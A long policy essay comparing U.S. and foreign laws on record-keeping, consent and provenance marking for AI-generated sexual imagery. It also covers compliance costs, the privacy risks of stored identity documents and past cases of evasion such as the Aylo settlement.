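A record of AI-generated text could document only that a model wrote the words. Text doesn't contain anyone's face or voice, and people may generally write about others without their permission, so there is no consent to document. An email impersonates somebody through its signature and address, which the sender can add after the model has finished.

Even that is difficult to prove from the text alone. Young and colleagues note that C2PA metadata works only for text in formats such as PDF and Office documents, and that paraphrasing can defeat every text watermark. The metadata is also lost when someone copies a sentence into a chat window.

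Watermark detectors can also mistake human writing for AI output. Google and Anthropic use a version of SynthID for text, and OpenAI offers a watermark called textGrain to business customers. Dao and colleagues point out that many such schemes guarantee a low false-alarm rate only on average across all possible secret keys, while a company picks one key and keeps it. If nine keys in ten never flag human writing and the tenth flags 10 percent of it, the average is 1 percent, but a company that picked the tenth key wrongly flags one human text in ten. Their rebuilt version of textGrain averaged close to the advertised 1 percent, but the rate was well above that for some keys. Their reconstruction of Google's detector exceeded its promised 1 percent rate on Python code with every key they tried.

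A log of generated text could still help in a particular fraud investigation, but finding a few impersonators would mean recording what millions of people asked a chatbot to write. California's disclosure rule covers images, video and audio but not text, and a record-keeping duty should probably do the same.

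## Which laws already require records of AI generation?

Utah's law is the closest AI equivalent to section 2257. From January 1, 2027, a generation service must get an identifiable person's consent before making a realistic sexual image of them, and must keep a record of that consent for at least seven years. Texas already holds companies responsible for consent, and California requires large AI companies to mark what their systems make. Section 2257 also applies to some AI images, though probably to fewer than its wording suggests.

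### Does section 2257 cover a deepfake?

The U.S. Code applies the record-keeping duty to any "digitally- or computer-manipulated image of an actual human being". The Justice Department adopted the same limit in 2005, a year before Congress adopted the phrase. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court had struck down a federal ban on virtual child pornography, meaning images made without a real child. Two people who commented on the department's draft regulations objected that the older wording, "computer generated image," went too far. In response, *Inspection of Records Relating to Depiction of Sexually Explicit Performances* (2005) applied the rule to people who manipulate images of actual human beings, but not to people who generate images of nobody real, such as cartoons.

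The Department of Justice repeated the point in its *Revised Regulations for Records Relating to Visual Depictions of Sexually Explicit Conduct* (2008), which covered simulated sex under section 2257A. It explained that "simulated" refers to real people pretending to have sex, not to computer-generated figures that only look real. An explicit image of a wholly invented person therefore needs no record, however realistic it is. That distinction was safe to draw in 2008, but an inspector who finds an unlabeled photorealistic image today cannot tell whether the website broke the law or the person shown does not exist.

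It is less clear how the law applies to deepfakes, which are realistic fakes of real people. If someone puts an actress's face on a performer in an existing pornographic film, the altered copy needs records for the original performer because it still shows a real person having real sex. The actress may also count as a performer, because the term includes any person "portrayed" engaging in explicit conduct.

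Suppose a boy runs a classmate's beach photograph through an app that undresses her. The result is a manipulated image of a real person, but the law also requires sexually explicit conduct, and she was only standing on a beach. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) supports this narrow reading, since it defines a primary producer by reference to a picture of a real person "engaged in actual or simulated sexually explicit conduct". However, lascivious display of the genitals counts as explicit conduct, and the finished picture portrays her displaying them, so a court could judge the picture alone. The narrow reading seems more likely to prevail, because courts tend to resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favor.

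Under the wide reading, an app that digitally undresses people would count as a producer. When a commenter asked the department in 2008 to exempt companies that merely pixelate explicit images, officials refused because blurring a picture of a person already creates a manipulated one. The exemption for hosts would not help the app's operator either, since it covers only companies that leave the content unaltered. The operator, and perhaps the customer as well, would have to examine the classmate's identity card before making the image. Both would face up to five years in prison for failing to do so, and prosecutors would not have to prove that she had refused consent.

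Another comment from 2008 imagined a news organization with a recording of a congressman having sex in a public place. It argued that nobody should have to check his identification, since the Constitution requires members of Congress to be at least 25. The department rejected the argument partly because the man might "only appear to be a Congressman". A film producer can settle that doubt by checking the performer's identification, but a journalist with a possible deepfake can only ask the congressman himself.

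### What Utah will require from 2027

Utah's House Bill 276 has two main parts. The Digital Voyeurism Prevention Act concerns consent to sexual images, and the other part concerns marking AI content of every kind. The enacted text, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Modifications* (2026), defines a generation service as one that lets users generate intimate images, processes their requests on computers it controls and not solely on the user's device, and delivers the images to them, so the law doesn't cover a person who runs an open-weight model at home.

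The act covers what it calls counterfeit intimate images, a category it takes from the federal Take It Down Act. Under the federal definition, a reasonable viewer must be unable to tell the image from an authentic one, so an obvious cartoon does not qualify. The depicted person must be recognizable, either by her face or by a unique physical feature, presumably including an unusual birthmark.

A service that lacks the depicted person's consent breaks the law as soon as it gives such an image to the customer who ordered it, even if nobody posts it.

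Utah defines consent as express permission, given freely and with full knowledge of the nature and purpose of the image. The person must give permission for each image before the service generates it, and may withdraw permission at any time. The service needs a system that obtains this permission directly from the person, assures their identity "with reasonable accuracy" and keeps a record of the consent for at least seven years. It may not ask for more personal information than it reasonably needs.

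The seven-year retention period matches the pornography rules, but little else does. Utah does not require a filing order, an index of aliases or a copy of the image. The image does not have to show where the record is, and no inspector may ask to see it. The state's Division of Consumer Protection will enforce the marking rules, but its list of duties does not include the consent rules, which depend on lawsuits by the people depicted or their heirs.

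The record also doesn't have to show anyone's age. The definition of consent sets no minimum age, presumably because a sexual image of a child is a serious crime even if the child agreed to it. A Utah file therefore proves consent but not age, the reverse of a section 2257 file. A company that makes licensed explicit images of real adults would be wise to keep both kinds of file.

The rule that consent must be specific to one image will be awkward for such a company. A performer who licenses her likeness for a year cannot sign one form to cover every image. She must also consent before each image exists, so she can only agree to a description of it. If the service saves her consent without the description, it may be unable to show later which image she agreed to. The act leaves open what happens to an image a customer already has if she withdraws her consent.

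A service can also be sued after the law lets it destroy the record. A depicted person may sue until ten years after the violation or three years after she discovered it or reasonably should have, whichever is later. If a service makes an image on March 1, 2027 and records her consent the same day, it may destroy the record on March 1, 2034, but she can sue until March 1, 2037. If she could not reasonably have found the image until 2040, she has until 2043. A careful service will therefore keep the record, and any personal information in it, for much longer than the law requires.

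### How a lawsuit in Utah would go

The depicted person can recover her actual losses, including for emotional distress, and her legal fees. If the service acted willfully, recklessly or maliciously, she can also recover punitive damages. She can win without proving any loss, and if she does, the judge must order the service to stop and to destroy its copies. But Utah sets no minimum award, so a victim who cannot quantify her distress may get little more than that order and her legal fees.

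The service has a safe harbor, which protects it from liability if it can prove that it met certain conditions. It must not present itself as a service for making counterfeit intimate images. It must have a written policy against making them without consent, publish the policy with a general description of its safeguards, and follow it in the case at hand. It must also run the consent system and act promptly when someone reports an image. A service that meets these conditions can escape liability even for an image made without consent, provided that its system was working as designed and it reasonably relied on the system's results. A victim whose former boyfriend defeated the identity check would then have no claim against the service.

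The safe harbor's conditions fit a general-purpose image generator better than an honest adult business. The law defines "counterfeit" by how an image was made, so an image made with full consent still counts. A company that advertises explicit scenes with licensed likenesses arguably presents itself as a maker of counterfeit intimate images. On that reading, it can never use the safe harbor, and one mistaken identification could make it liable.

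A service can also keep the safe harbor without running a consent system if its policy and technical safeguards "categorically prevent" intimate images. Most large companies will probably choose this, since a filter they already have costs less than checking the identity of strangers. The law may then produce few consent records, and its main effect may be to lead services not to generate intimate images.

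Before the court considers any of this, the depicted person's complaint must meet an unusually strict standard. It must set out specific facts, including dates, communications and other evidence, showing that the service does not qualify for the safe harbor. If the first complaint fails, the judge dismisses the case but lets her amend the complaint. If an amended complaint also fails, the case ends and she must pay the service's legal fees for that stage.

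One fact she may rely on is that the service delivered an image of her without requesting or obtaining her consent, and she knows whether anyone asked her. But she may not know which service made the image, and the consent rules don't require the file to identify it.

Utah places lighter duties on social networks. A platform must remove a reported image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. It does not need to hold the consent record, so Utah has no equivalent of section 2257's secondary producer. As a result, depicted people's details are not copied to every site that shows the picture, but a platform cannot check whether consent exists when an image is disputed.

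Utah's law specifies that its platform rules do not alter section 230. Its rules for generation services have no such provision, and they define a generation service using section 230's term "interactive computer service." Some defendant will presumably claim section 230 protection, but the claim looks weak when the company's own model made the image, because section 230 protects a service from liability for other people's content.

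### What changed before the bill passed

In January 2026 the Utah Legislature was considering a version of the law that required a service to verify consent and the identity of the person giving it, and to keep a record of the verification. Under the final law, the service "assures" that person's identity and keeps a record of the consent. A court would have to decide whether "assures" is a lower standard than "verifies", but the change to the record matters more. A record of verification would have shown how the service knew who was answering. A service could now argue that a stored "yes" satisfies the law, although that record would be poor evidence against someone who denies giving consent.

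The version before the Utah Legislature on February 26 explicitly shifted the burden of proof. Once the depicted person proved that the service had made and delivered an image of her without her consent, the service would have had to prove that it had followed its published policy. Lawmakers deleted that clause, but the deletion has limited effect because the safe harbor still protects a service only if it "demonstrates" that it met the conditions, which include following the policy. Under both the draft and the law, the depicted person presumably has to prove that she never consented, and neither treats a missing record as proof of that.

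Two other changes narrowed the law. The February draft covered any AI-made intimate image of an identifiable person, realistic or not, and its list of explicit conduct included partial nudity. The final text uses the federal definitions of covered images and explicit conduct instead. Lawmakers later added the exemption for services that block intimate images.

According to Utah Public Radio's *Utah targets explicit deepfake images with new takedown law*, the bill's sponsor, Representative Ariel Defay, worked on it with almost every large technology company operating in the state and wanted to protect the industry from frivolous lawsuits. The Abundance Institute, a policy group that favors light regulation, still called the wording too vague and predicted that small companies would avoid Utah. The founder of a local identity-checking firm praised the law, but his company might well sell the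 checks that the law requires.

### Texas asks about the source photograph

Texas acted earlier, with a law that BillSponsor's bill-tracking page *Texas House Bill 581* (2025) dates to June 20, 2025. The law applies to companies that offer the public a tool for creating artificial sexual material harmful to minors, which in practice means AI pornography. Under the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 581*, these companies must, with one exception, ensure that anyone "used as a source" for the material is at least 18 and has agreed to the use of their face and body.

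This duty covers both age and consent, which section 2257 and the Utah law address separately. It requires companies to get these facts right but does not require them to keep records. A company that wants to defend itself will need records anyway, and will have to decide for itself what they should contain. Texas is more wary of records about customers. In analyzing an earlier version of the bill, the Texas Legislature noted that companies would have to check that the tool's users were adults but could not keep the identifying information from those checks.

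Texas and Utah also identify the depicted person differently. Texas's rule covers the person whose face and body went into the tool, while Utah's covers anyone recognizable in the result. If a customer types a detailed description of a neighbor and the image resembles her, Utah's rule applies, but it is doubtful that Texas would treat her as a source. If a customer uploads her photograph and the tool changes the face beyond recognition, Texas still requires her consent and Utah does not. The Texas test is much easier for software to apply because it can always detect whether somebody uploaded a photograph.

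A 2025 North Carolina law also addresses age and consent, but for performers on pornography websites, so it is closer to an extension of section 2257 than to a rule about AI generation.

### California puts the record in the file

The California AI Transparency Act requires details of an image's origin to be stored in the file itself. It covers anyone who produces a generative system that has more than a million monthly visitors or users and is publicly accessible in the state. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) set a start date of January 1, 2026, which lawmakers later moved to August 2. Platforms with more than two million monthly users must show people this data from January 1, 2027. Camera makers must embed similar data from 2028, so that genuine photographs can also carry a mark.

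AB 2713, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed in April, became law on September 30, 2026. It began as a copyright fix. Platforms could meet their duty by letting users download a post together with its provenance data, and copyright owners feared that this would encourage piracy. The final version lets users download the data without the post, in a format that is hard to attach to an unrelated file. A forger therefore can't easily move the proof of origin from a genuine photograph to a fake.

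AB 2713 also specifies what a platform must display, including the name of the AI system or camera and whether the file carries a digital signature. A platform may not knowingly strip the data from anything users upload or download, as far as technically feasible. It can ignore data that does not follow a widely adopted standard, and it does not have to keep or show personal information.

California requires a record of AI generation but sets no period for keeping it, since the record is embedded in the file. If a screenshot strips out the data, the company may have no record unless it chose to keep a log. The only hint of a retention duty is that a company may put the details on a permanent web page and embed only a link.

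Utah's marking rules copy much of this, including the thresholds of one and two million users, but require less. An AI company must embed the time and date of an image and a digital signature sufficient to prove that AI made or substantially altered it. Instead of the signature, the company may embed the name of the "capture device manufacturer," an option lawmakers seem to have carried over from the rule for cameras. Unlike California, Utah does not require the company's name, the model version or a unique identifier.

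The missing identifier could have linked the image to the consent record. Utah will require a service to hold proof of consent and may require the same service to mark the image, but nothing connects the two. An image that also complies with California's law will carry a number that could connect them, if the service files its consent records under that number. Utah has a stricter rule for its own websites. Where fake material on a state agency's website could cause harm, the state must publish a provenance record that includes an identifier for the content and for any earlier versions.

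### Logs and bans outside the United States

The European Union's AI Act requires systems it classifies as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, to record events automatically. Their providers must keep the logs for at least six months. The EU has postponed these requirements, and they would not cover an ordinary image generator. For apps that undress people in photographs, the EU chose a ban instead of record-keeping rules, and the ban applies from December 2, 2026.

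China's 2025 labeling measures come closer to requiring records of individual outputs. A service must normally label what it generates, but it may supply an image without a visible label if the user requests this and accepts responsibility for labeling it. The service must then keep logs, including information about the recipient, for at least six months. Such a log could identify who made an abusive image but contains nothing about the person shown in it. India's 2026 rules on synthetic content also rely mainly on labels and embedded data.

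### Duties that follow the image and duties that follow the company

The American laws differ most in what sets off the duty:

| Law | Trigger | What the company must have | How long | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 2257 | Sexually explicit images of real people | Proof of identity and age, and a copy of the image | Seven years | A crime, with up to five years in prison for a first offense |
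| Utah, consent rules | Realistic intimate images of identifiable people, made on a service's own computers | The depicted person's consent to that image | At least seven years | The service may lose its safe harbor when she sues |
| Texas | Public tools for making AI sexual material | Assurance that each source person is an adult who agreed | No period in the consent rule | A civil penalty |
| California, rules for AI companies | Any image, video or audio from a system with over a million monthly users | Company, system and version, time and unique identifier, all embedded in the file | No period | A civil penalty |
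| Utah, marking rules | The same kinds of output, with the same threshold | Time and a digital signature, embedded in the file | No period | A fine of up to $2,500 per violation |

Section 2257 and the consent rules in Utah and Texas apply based on what an image shows. A company that generates only landscapes has no duties under them, but someone has to decide which images qualify. The marking rules apply based on the size of the system. A covered company marks everything, so it doesn't need a classifier to comply, but the marks don't record consent, and small services aren't covered.

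It is unclear how many undressing apps would escape California's law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) cites a lawsuit by the San Francisco city attorney alleging that people visited such sites more than 200 million times in the first half of 2024, or about 33 million times a month. Some people visit repeatedly, and the visits were spread over many sites, but the most popular ones could easily pass a threshold of a million monthly visitors. Their operators might still argue that they do not "produce" an AI system if they only put a payment page in front of a model that somebody else published. That argument would not work under Utah's consent rules, which apply to whoever operates the service, regardless of how many customers it has.

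## What does compliance cost, and who pays?

Like Utah's consent rules, section 2257 applies to businesses of every size. Small producers of adult content have long complained about the cost of complying, and the government has mostly answered that the cost is minor. Filing was the expensive part for these producers, because they met their performers in person and most already asked them for ID. An AI generation service can file records automatically for almost nothing, but identifying the person depicted is harder because the service has never met them.

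### Estimates from $33 to $345,800

Before the Department of Justice updated its rules in 2005, it asked businesses what the paperwork would cost them. Nobody gave a figure, and the department concluded that the costs "remain uncertain."

For the 2008 rule, the Department of Justice counted about 500,000 websites run by 5,000 businesses, 4,000 of them small. It assumed that two million depictions of actual sex would need records and that each record would take six minutes, which comes to 200,000 hours in all, or 40 hours per business. Two million depictions is an average of only four per website, although one commenter described sites with many thousands of explicit pages. The total depends heavily on what counts as one depiction. A photographer who takes a thousand pictures at a shoot and thinks each one needs its own record would spend 100 hours on them.

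The rule also gives a much lower figure, $33 a year per producer, which covers only producers of simulated scenes who do not qualify for an exemption. The department assumed that three million such depictions are made each year and that 90 percent are exempt. It estimated that the remaining 300,000 would take 30,000 hours at $10 an hour, plus ten cents each for processing, and divided the $330,000 total among 10,000 producers.

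The department had originally estimated about 1,100 producers of simulated scenes, and a commenter said this was a hundred times too low. The department accepted 100,000 for its calculation and assumed 10 percent of them would not be exempt, but it left the number of depictions at three million. This spread the same cost over about ninety times as many businesses. Under the original estimate, the cost per producer would have been nearly $3,000.

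The industry's estimates were far higher. They all concerned the version of the rule proposed in 2007, which required paper copies at the producer's own premises and a full statement on every web page:

| Who estimated | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Georgetown Economic Services, in a study submitted to the department | $5,000 a month | Average running cost for a small business, before the cost of converting old records |
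| A commenter writing about secondary producers | $30,000 | A records custodian working at least 20 hours a week |
| A poll of businesses | Over $210,000 | What the average business expected to pay |
| One adult business | $250,000 | Its total compliance cost, about a quarter of its net revenue |
| A site where people post personal profiles | $345,800 | Staff, filing cabinets and storage for records on 205,000 users |

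The department thought the gap between estimates of $30,000 and $210,000 cast doubt on all of them, and it pointed out that every commenter had a reason to exaggerate. It also dropped the requirement for paper copies, let websites put the statement behind a link, and allowed producers to pay an outside custodian to hold the records. These changes reduced costs, so the industry's figures are poor evidence of what the final rule cost.

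The rule's most useful cost figures are prices that compliance companies were already advertising. One charged $8,000 to track performers, documents and titles. Another charged $1,500 to start and $60 a month, or $2,220 for the first year. The department reasoned that even a business earning well under $6.5 million a year could afford that. But another commenter had described women who posted explicit pictures of themselves and earned between $15,000 and $50,000 a year. The first year of the cheaper service would have cost them between 4 and 15 percent of their annual income.

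### What producers said they paid

The 2013 trial produced one detailed account of actual costs. Linda Wilson, office manager of the Sinclair Institute, a sex-education company, testified that the company spent about $75,000 a year on compliance and that the records took 20 hours of her week. Baylson reports that the company occasionally held "fire drills" to practice producing files for an inspector.

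Wilson's hours alone come to about a thousand a year, compared with the 40 that the government's figures imply for an average business. Sinclair was not average, since it described itself as the largest company of its kind and also kept records for films it bought from others. Even so, its costs seem much closer to the industry's monthly estimate than to the government's.

Small producers talked about time and working conditions more than money. The inspection rules required records to be available at least 20 hours a week, which is hard for someone who works alone and is often away. Barbara Nitke, a photographer who kept her files at home, said she was not there that many hours. She also had to prepare three cross-referenced sets of documents for each explicit picture, so she updated her website less often. Dave Levingston, another photographer, called the record-keeping rules incomprehensible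 and did not follow them. He avoided poses that might count as simulated sex and took some pictures off his website.

Others presumably paid nothing because they ignored the law. In 2004 a commenter told the department that he had built a system to help website owners comply while protecting performers' identities. No owner had used it, because they thought prosecution extremely unlikely and believed a court ruling protected them. The department took this as a sign that the industry was exaggerating the burden. It is at least as good evidence that many sites were not complying at all, which would have put those that did at a disadvantage.

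### Why republishers and anonymous contributors paid most

A film studio checks a performer's license once, when she arrives. A company that resells the film has to get a copy of her records from the studio, match them to the right performer, and index her appearances across everything else it sells. Wilson said cross-referencing was the worst part of her job, particularly for films Sinclair had not made. Jeffrey Douglas, the industry lawyer, testified that distributors also hired "screeners" to check that labels on incoming products were in the right place.

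Records for old material were even harder to get. Thirty-six commenters complained in 2004 that republishers would need records for thousands of images from producers who had moved or closed. The Justice Department answered the following year that a prudent publisher would have collected the records at the time. David Steinberg, a photographer, said the law kept him from publishing an American edition of a Norwegian erotic magazine because he could not get the required records for its European models.

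An outside custodian solves part of the problem. Marie Levine, the performer known as Nina Hartley, was afraid to publish her home address on her website until a custodian held her files. According to Douglas, though, a producer remained criminally liable if the custodian made a mistake.

People who wanted to stay anonymous had to identify themselves or not take part. Betty Dodson and Carlin Ross ran an online gallery where people sent in photographs of their genitals with a short essay, to show that ordinary bodies vary. It had collected more than 2,000 images without asking for names. Once the law covered such pictures, the two women had to ask for ID, and submissions almost stopped. They removed all but 200 to 300 images because they had no records for the rest.

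Baylson found that the law had made only two of the plaintiffs' projects practically impossible, the gallery and Barbara Alper's plan to photograph anonymous sex on Fire Island. In the 2015 appeal, Smith noted that Alper's subjects could remain anonymous to one another, since only she would need to see their documents, though inspectors could see them too. That is a fair point about Fire Island, but it would not reassure a gallery contributor who mainly worries that any list exists.

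The profile site in the table had a similar problem on a much larger scale. The department replied that a site which only lets users post is not a producer, so it had no duty to keep records. That duty fell on the users, so a woman who posted an explicit picture of herself would have to keep a record of her own age and tell the public where to find it.

### The exemption for mainstream film

Congress gave some producers a much cheaper option in section 2257A(h). A company can avoid the record-keeping and labeling rules by certifying to the Attorney General that it already collects the name, address and birth date of every performer it employs, for tax, labor or similar reasons. The other main conditions, according to the Department of Justice's *28 C.F.R. Part 75 Small Business Compliance Guide* (2012), are that the work is a commercial product meant for commercial distribution and that an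 ordinary person would not take it for child pornography. The last condition does not apply to works regulated by the Federal Communications Commission, such as television broadcasts.

The exemption was meant for mainstream film and television, whose payroll records Congress thought already served the same purpose. The department's first draft would have undone much of the benefit. It would have required a new certification every two years, with lists of the titles involved and of those featuring performers who were not employees. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Revised Age-Verification Rules Under Sections 2257* (2008), a law firm's note to clients, said this came close to full record-keeping. Commenters objected that lawyers would have to watch thousands of hours of film to decide which scenes belonged on the lists. The final rule requires one short letter, amended when necessary, which the department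 thought would take less than two hours and cost at most $50.

It is unclear how many producers use the exemption. The department wrote that it could not estimate how many would qualify, and then assumed 90 percent. The annual report to Congress required by U.S. Code section 2257A(k) covers inspections, investigations and prosecutions, but not certifications.

The exemption covers simulated sex and lascivious display but not actual intercourse, so a pornography studio cannot use it, however good its payroll records are. Commenters asked the department to extend it to such studios, but the department said the statute did not allow this. A distributor of a foreign drama with a simulated sex scene can also rely on the foreign producer's assurance that no minor appears in it, an option Steinberg did not have for photographs of actual sex.

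An AI law could copy the useful part of adult-content law by letting companies certify that they already hold the required records. A film studio that makes a digital double of an actor could do this because it already has his contract, but a start-up that lets strangers upload photographs could not, because it has no contracts with the people in them.

### Storing the records is cheap

Suppose a large service makes ten million covered images a day, a deliberately high figure that is about 37 times the estimated rate for Grok's sexualized images last winter. At two kilobytes per record, the service would add 20 gigabytes of records a day, or about 51 terabytes over seven years. Standard cloud storage has long cost around $23 per terabyte per month, so storing all seven years of records would cost about $14,000 a year.

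Keeping a copy of every image, as section 2257 requires, would cost far more. At one megabyte each, seven years of images would fill roughly 25,600 terabytes and cost about $7 million a year to store, which a company of this size could still afford.

### Checking people is expensive

Identity checks are much more expensive than storage. Stripe, the payments company, has advertised them at $1.50 each, which covers a scan of a government ID and a matching selfie. The bill for the same service depends almost entirely on how often it can reuse a check:

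| Covered images per check | Checks a year | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.65 billion | $5.5 billion |
| 10 | 365 million | $548 million |
| 1,000 | 3.65 million | $5.5 million |

A large customer would negotiate a lower price, but no plausible discount would matter as much as reuse. The bottom row applies to a business built on licensed performers, or on customers who make many pictures of themselves. The top row applies to images of strangers who each appear once. No company would pay the top-row cost, so it would block those images instead, as Utah's safe harbor allows.

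Classifier errors add to the cost. In the earlier example, a service makes ten million images of all kinds a day, and its software flags 109,400 of them. A fresh check for each flagged image would cost about $60 million a year, including $55 million for images the law does not cover. In practice, many customers making swimwear advertisements would go to another service, so part of the company's cost would be lost sales.

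A two-person start-up that makes 2,000 covered images a month, with ten images per check, would need 2,400 checks a year, which would cost $3,600. It would also have to build the consent system and get legal advice. If that took $30,000 worth of work, the first year would cost $33,600, or $1.40 an image. A large service that spent $6 million on the same work would add less than a fifth of a cent to each image. The start-up's main problem is therefore the fixed cost, which a law could reduce by letting small companies share an approved outside system, much as pornographers share custodians.

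Compliance also takes the depicted person's time. Utah requires consent for each image. At ten seconds per request, a performer would need nearly three hours to approve a thousand pictures, and more than a working year to approve a million. It could be worse for someone who has never licensed her likeness, because a service that contacted her whenever a customer uploaded her photograph would repeatedly ask her to approve fake nudes of herself. Refusing customers' requests about anyone who has not registered would avoid this and cost less.

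### Where the identity documents end up

Sixty-two commenters warned in 2004 that copies of performers' licenses could expose them to identity theft or violence. The Justice Department replied that employers hold similar information about their workers, and that nobody had shown a crime connected to these records.

In January 2020 the security firm vpnMentor reported that PussyCash, a network of adult webcam sites, had left a storage folder open to anyone on the internet. The folder held about 20 gigabytes of files on more than 4,000 models, including signed release forms and scans of passports and driver's licenses. PussyCash closed the folder after vpnMentor contacted it. It is not known whether criminals had found the folder first, but a leaked file would reveal both a model's legal identity and their work in pornography.

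General age checks carry the same danger. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that attackers had broken into a customer-support contractor's systems and might have exposed photographs of about 70,000 users' government IDs. Many of these users had sent the photographs to appeal decisions about their age.

Section 2257 multiplies the privacy risk to performers because every republisher needs its own copy of their ID. If 50 websites license one video, 51 businesses hold the performer's ID, and its safety depends on the least careful of them. One commenter on the draft 2008 rule calculated that the retention periods could add up to 17 years if a producer left the business and the company later dissolved.

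A generation service could keep much less. Once it has matched the ID to the selfie, it could delete both and store only the result, a coded reference to the person, and the person's signed approval. These records are cheaper to protect but weaker as evidence. If the person later claims to have been impersonated, the service could show that its software accepted an ID and a face, but not which ones. As a compromise, it could keep the scans for a few months, encrypted and separate from the consent records, to give the person time to object.

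### When a court forbids deletion

A company that promises to delete its records may not be able to keep that promise. The *New York Times* and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted evidence that ChatGPT reproduced their articles. They argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall would be especially likely to delete their chats. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it.

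OpenAI normally removes a deleted chat within 30 days. The order covered people using the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, but not Enterprise or Edu. It also covered software developers without an agreement that OpenAI would store none of their data. OpenAI objected that complying would break its privacy promises to millions of people who had nothing to do with the case. One user who tried to join the case called the order mass surveillance. Wang rejected that description because a private company was holding the data for a lawsuit, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order in June.

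OpenAI's duty to save newly deleted chats ended on September 26, 2025, under an agreement that Wang approved in October. It still had to keep the chats it had already saved and continue preserving those from accounts the publishers had identified. Wang later ordered it to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

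A company may be allowed to delete a consent record after seven years, but an unrelated lawsuit can require it to keep the record longer and hand it to opposing lawyers. Section 2257 bars the use of its records as evidence except in a few kinds of case. An AI law could also bar anyone from demanding consent records in unrelated litigation, which would protect the people depicted without making the records less useful to a victim who sues over her own image.

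## How are record-keeping duties evaded?

Section 2257 burdens producers who try to comply. Others have ignored the law, deceived the people who keep the records, or produced paperwork that proved nothing. Generative AI makes most of these evasions easier and adds a new one, claiming that film of a real person is artificial.

### A 15-year-old with a driver's license

In 1984 a runaway from Ohio, aged fifteen and a half, arrived in Los Angeles with a fake driver's license and birth certificate giving her age as 22. She performed as Traci Lords and was a star before she turned 17. The scandal broke in July 1986 and cost the industry millions of dollars, according to Richards and Calvert's 2007 law review article *The Legacy of Lords*. Congress passed section 2257 partly to prevent another such case.

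Record-keeping rules might not catch an underage performer who has a convincing forged license, because a producer who copies the license has complied. The current rules would have been more useful in the case of Alexandria Quinn, who made as many as 60 films while under age before her case came to light in 1991. She had a fake Canadian birth certificate and a college ID, but an American producer now needs a government photo ID.

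AI makes it easier to evade record-keeping duties with false proof of identity. A film producer can check an identity card against the performer in person, but a generation service receives only images from a stranger, and software can now fake both the card and the face. In 2024 reporters found a website selling AI-made pictures of identity documents for $15, and one of them passed a cryptocurrency exchange's identity check.

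### Consent from the wrong person

A record can also be false because someone lied to the person shown. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, the studio GirlsDoPorn got women to agree to be filmed by promising that the videos were for private use, then put them on its Pornhub channel. Pornhub carried the studio's videos between 2016 and 2019. The FTC and the state of Utah sued Pornhub's owner, Aylo, and the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) puts Aylo's referral fees from GirlsDoPorn at about $350,000. A signed release from one of these women would show that she agreed to something, but not what the studio had told her.

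An AI service's customer can answer for the person depicted, so he doesn't need to deceive her. *He used Pornhub as the gun* (Kenner, 2026) describes an ex-boyfriend who did much the same with real videos. In 2019 he opened Pornhub accounts in the name of a woman called Tina and posted videos of her more than 100 times, with her address, phone number and employer. She says he had coerced her into making the videos. Pornhub did not check uploaders' identities at the time, so it could not tell that someone else held the accounts.

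Utah's law tries to prevent this by requiring a service to get permission directly from the depicted person. But a service that has never met her has to find her first, and the easiest way is to ask the customer for her phone number. Someone like Tina's ex-boyfriend would presumably give a number he controlled. Services that accept only people who have registered themselves would be harder to fool, though an impostor could still try to register in her name.

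### Abusers who never had a file

People who film crimes do not keep records on their victims. Two lawsuits against Aylo, filed in California and Alabama in 2021, concern such videos. In the California case, a woman alleged that an ex-boyfriend had posted videos of her at 16. One of the Alabama plaintiffs said that a man had drugged and raped her at 16 and then earned money from the videos through a Pornhub program for amateur performers.

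Section 2257 can still work against an abuser who needs a legitimate business to publish the material, if the business asks for proof of age. With an open-weight model, he may not need a business. He can make the image on his own computer without ever being in the same room as the person depicted. The Internet Watch Foundation warned in 2023 that offenders could download everything they needed and then generate images of child abuse offline, where nobody could detect it.

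People who run models at home are the largest gap in any record-keeping duty for AI. Utah's law leaves them out. A legislature could include them, but they would be no more likely to keep honest records than the men in the two lawsuits.

### Websites that left the records to the uploader

Section 2257 exempts sites that only host content, so a site built on user uploads can carry millions of videos without holding any proof of age. Until December 2020, according to the FTC, Aylo let anyone add videos to Pornhub and its other free sites without checking the identity, age or consent of the uploader or the people shown.

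When Aylo did ask for records, many did not exist:

| Material on Aylo's sites | What the FTC says was missing |
|---|---|
| Videos from professional studios on the free sites | In January 2021, over 700 of about 3,800 studios could not supply records for thousands of videos |
| Users' videos on Pornhub Premium, a paid site | Aylo required no documents until December 2020 |
| Videos on six other paid sites | In January 2021, more than 8,000 had no proof of identity and age |

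The last row is the most damaging, because Aylo described itself as a secondary producer of the films on its paid sites and was itself responsible for the records. Since at least 2012 it had told subscribers that it held records for every video, and in 2020 it told the banks that handled its Visa and Mastercard payments the same thing.

Performers whose records are missing were not necessarily children, and the complaint gives no figure for how many were. As a result of a separate review, Aylo removed over 8,900 videos of child sexual abuse from its free sites between June and December 2020, and more than 347,000 that it classed as nonconsensual.

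The FTC accused Aylo of unfair practices and of deceiving its customers, including about the records, but did not charge it with breaking section 2257. Aylo agreed to pay $5 million in a September 2025 settlement, which a judge approved within a week (MLex, *US judge approves FTC, Utah settlement with Aylo*, 2025). Aylo told The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) that the material predated 2020 and that the settlement required no substantive change to practices already in place or in progress.

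The resulting order goes further than section 2257. Aylo must verify that everyone shown is an adult who consented to both filming and publication. Ferguson (2025) notes in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* that the order's definition of content includes computer-generated images, so it seems to cover deepfakes too. The Utah Attorney General says that Aylo must take down older videos until it has verified them, and that an independent auditor will check compliance every two years for ten years.

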